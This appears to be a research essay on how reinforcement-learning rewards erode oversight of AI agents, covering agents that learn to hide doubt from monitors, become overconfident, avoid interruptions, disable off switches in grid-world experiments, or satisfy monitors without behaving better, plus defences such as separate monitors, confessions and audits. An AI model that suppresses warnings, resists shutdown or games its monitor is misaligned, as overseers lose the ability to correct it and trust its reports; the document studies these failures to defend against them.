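Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a reward of 1 for a finished task, 0 for a failed one, and 0.5 for one it hands to a person. On one task, the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone. In ten attempts, it expresses doubt and hands the task over five times. It works alone the other five times and succeeds in three of them. The average reward is (5 × 0.5 + 3) / 10 = 0.55.

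GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Every handover scores 0.05 below that average, while the attempts without a handover average 0.60, so training makes the agent express doubt less often. After enough rounds, it will seldom express doubt on any task where its chance of success is above 50%. It still fails this task 40% of the time, but no longer warns the monitor.

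The agent has learned the best policy for its rewards, but the rewards don't match the operator's losses. In the first section's example, a failure meant a loss of 1,000 and a handover a loss of 30, so the agent should hand over whenever its chance of success is below 97%. To teach that threshold, the developer would have to set the handover reward to 0.97.

Agents can learn to ask less often without being explicitly penalised for asking. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on maths problems that all had answers, so "I don't know" was never rewarded. This training could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79% of a set of unanswerable word problems, compared with none after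 ordinary training. It also declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although it had trained only on maths. But the smallest model barely improved, and three of the four lost 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on a small set of competition problems.

A direct reward for abstaining is hard to set. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. With no reward for abstaining, it abstained on 1.7% of questions. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and got nothing right, although in principle that reward should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%. The agent probably learned to abstain before it learned to search, because abstaining takes one step and a successful search takes several. An agent that had first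 studied 5,000 example searches didn't start abstaining on nearly every question, but a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered its share of right answers from 55.2% to 48.8%.

Their solution bases the reward for abstaining on p, the model's earlier success rate on each question. In the best version, this reward was 1 − p^0.2, adjusted if the agent abstained too often or too rarely overall. Before the adjustment, the reward was 0.13 on a question the model used to get right half the time and 0.45 on one it got right 5% of the time. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The developer first has to run the model on the whole training set to estimate p, which would take a lot of compute for agents whose tasks last hours.

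Another design, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), gives a model no bonus merely for staying silent when a request is clear. It requires each training request to be labeled as ambiguous or clear.

Rewarding caution can also make an agent less useful without improving its judgement. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, had an answer accuracy of 24.5%, compared with 57.9% for its baseline. Much of the drop came from abstaining on questions that other models answered correctly. It was also slightly less accurate than the baseline on the questions it attempted.

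### When training shifts the internal signal

Training also changes token probabilities, which some monitors use instead of what the agent says about itself. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, rewarding only right answers. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between answers. A monitor that called a person whenever confidence was below 0.90 would have called far less often after training, although the model still got more than half of the problems wrong.

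Training with rewards can make a model overconfident because the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on right answers, and the model gets no reward for spreading its probability when it should be unsure. On an unfamiliar problem, it may then put just as much probability on a wrong answer.

Resetting the threshold fixes only part of the problem, because the model's token probabilities also became slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 across five sets of maths problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in another model, where training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them.

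Jin and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A version that kept entropy near its starting level scored higher on AIME 2024 than one trained without the reward, so better performance didn't require more overconfidence, at least for this model on maths.

Training can also raise entropy, as *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found in runs that were prone to collapse. A monitor with a fixed entropy threshold would call people more often as such a run went on. As with KnowNo, the operator therefore has to reset the threshold for each new version of a model, even if the developer never trained it on the monitor's output.

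### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes. A coding agent could similarly learn to favour tools that the monitor rarely blocks, because runs that use them finish more often.

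"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. The classic algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next. For the second part, Q-learning uses the best possible next action, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows.

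If the shutdown counts as an action forced on the robot, the two algorithms reach different conclusions about going outside (ignoring any discount for delay):

- Q-learning values it at 1, because the best next action is to carry a box. The robot keeps going out.
- Sarsa values it at 0.5, because half the time the next action is a shutdown. The robot stays in.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible if the agent still tries every action in every situation often enough. The probability of an interruption therefore has to start below 1 and can approach 1 only over time. A monitor that guards a production database has to block every unauthorised deletion from the first day, so an agent would have to do this part of its learning in a simulation.

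Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted runs can also bias what the agent learns. If a developer fine-tunes the agent only on runs that didn't end in a handover, the agent learns mainly from runs in which it expressed little doubt.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the problem. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the action an agent chooses is always the one that takes place. The paper's modified-action version adds a rule that can replace the chosen action, which can represent a supervisor's override or a mechanical fault. An agent can avoid overrides by changing its current action so that it doesn't trigger one, or by steering towards situations where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch in advance.

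Researchers tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random.

| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Disabled the switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
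| Virtual Sarsa (uses the action the agent would have chosen) | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the action that took place) | Allows for later overrides, but not for one on the current action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (keep the policies that earn the most) | Adapts to all of them | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the switch alone also ignored the damage from the whisky. An agent that ignores every change to its actions won't resist a supervisor, but it won't protect its own ability to function either. A designer who wants an agent that accepts supervision and still protects its ability to function has to choose which changes the algorithm treats as overrides and which as ordinary consequences.

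In a third test, the Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit a flaw in its reward and the supervisor kept stopping it, which at least made the flaw visible. Evolution strategies got more reward in this test, because an agent optimised against a monitor can learn to satisfy it without behaving better.

Methods such as GRPO reinforce whatever raised the reward for a whole run, so language-model agents probably resemble the last row of the table more than the first. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Until someone shows that they can, developers should expect interruptions to change an agent's behaviour if they lower its reward.

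### The off-switch game

A designer could instead give the agent an incentive to let a person interrupt it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what she prefers. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because she stops every bad action. The robot therefore does better by not disabling its off switch.

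Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a perfectly rational person decide whether to switch a robot off is never worse than having the robot decide alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision carries information about the action. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be no better than the best choice the robot could make alone.

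The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At a 99% chance of a good outcome, acting yields 9.8 and deferring to a person who never makes mistakes yields 9.9. If she makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, deferring yields 0.99 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 10 = 9.7, so acting is better. With these payoffs, deferring beats acting only when the robot is more likely to be wrong than the person is. This is the handover rule from the first section, except that it doesn't account for the person's time.

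One reply is that a well-informed agent shouldn't always defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues, who showed that when people make mistakes, an agent can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions.

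This reply works only if the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent believes the chance of a good outcome is 99% when it is really 80%, acting yields 6 on average, while deferring to a person who errs 2% of the time yields 7.8. Training that makes an agent overconfident therefore removes its reason to defer in cases where deferring would help.

Other researchers propose keeping the agent uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty about her preferences. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty to make it defer more reduced its value most when it had many actions to choose from, as a coding agent does.

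A third group of proposals would make deference independent of uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that uses lexicographic utilities, which rank goals so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. An agent built this way provably accepts correction without needing to be uncertain about preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an agent's preferences about being shut down and its preferences about outcomes should be independent of each other. Such an agent would defer even when confident, which is what a monitor needs, but developers would need a way to train these preferences into a language model.

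The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources may do better to disable the switch, learn her preferences from those sources, and then decide for itself. Most software agents have other sources, such as files and messages.

### Protecting the signal

The simplest defence is to compute the signal in a separate system. Training the agent then can't change the monitor, but it can still change the monitor's input. Ma and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether answers were right from statistics of the trained model's tokens. On AIME 2024, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the token probabilities alone. A log of refused commands is harder to distort, though an agent can still learn to avoid commands that get refused. The operator also has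 to run and update a second system, which has less information about the agent's plans than the agent does.

Developers can also keep the signal out of the training reward, with no penalty for doubt, alarms or handovers. They would also have to avoid choosing between versions of a model by how few alarms each one raises, because that selects for quiet agents just as a penalty would. Without a penalty, the agent may ask more questions than people have time to answer, and the developer can't use the monitor's findings to correct its behaviour. Internal signals can still shift, since Ma and colleagues' model became overconfident when rewarded only for right answers. Rewarding a model for its own certainty is riskier. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied methods that do this and found that some needed large batches of data to prevent the model from collapsing early.

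If the reward has to depend on handovers, the developer can try to remove the agent's incentive to influence them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. In training, the developer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still use the short path.

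A developer could apply this to the coding agent that earned 0.5 for each handover. If a trusted earlier version handed over the same task 40% of the time, the developer could score every run as if the chance of a handover were 40%, whatever the agent said. The reward would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 if the agent's own work succeeded and 0.2 if it failed, so expressing doubt would no longer lower it.

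To calculate these scores, the developer needs to find out how each interrupted run would have ended, perhaps by letting a copy of the agent finish in a sandbox. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't provide this kind of information for effects over more than one step, so the method needs a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

The method also doesn't eliminate side effects. In a simulated recommendation service, it slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a signal also removes its incentive to make the signal accurate.

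A separate reward for honesty can supply that incentive. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method in which a model completes a task and then writes a separate confession of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The confession also covers what the model was uncertain about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it reduces the reward for the task.

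Ma and colleagues do something similar with numerical confidence. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence figure. Training uses one reward for correctness, which affects only how the model writes answers, and another for the accuracy of the figure, which affects only how it writes figures. On AIME 2024, the model got about as many answers right as it did after ordinary training, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.91 instead of 0.56. A method that combined both aims in one reward got 32.8% of answers right, compared with 41.6% for the separate rewards.

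Complete separation may not be necessary. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) improved both accuracy and calibration in maths and coding by having the model learn more from answers where its confidence didn't match the result.

These reports arrive after the work is done, too late to prevent a deletion, and someone has to judge whether they are honest. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues that if a model falsely reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the original work. If the confidence figure triggers handovers and later training rewards the agent for avoiding them, the agent again has a stake in what it reports, as it did in the Confidence Game.

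An operator can test whether the monitor still works after an update without knowing how the signal changed. To do this, the operator runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and compares how many of each version's failures the monitor flags. This would reveal an agent that has stopped asking for help or whose internal signals have shifted. It may miss an agent that has learned to avoid triggering the monitor in live work, so the operator also needs to audit a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag.

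The main difficulty is collecting enough failures. If the share of failures that the monitor flags drops from 60% to 40%, an operator needs about 100 failures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the agent fails one task in ten, the operator has to run about 1,000 tasks per version.
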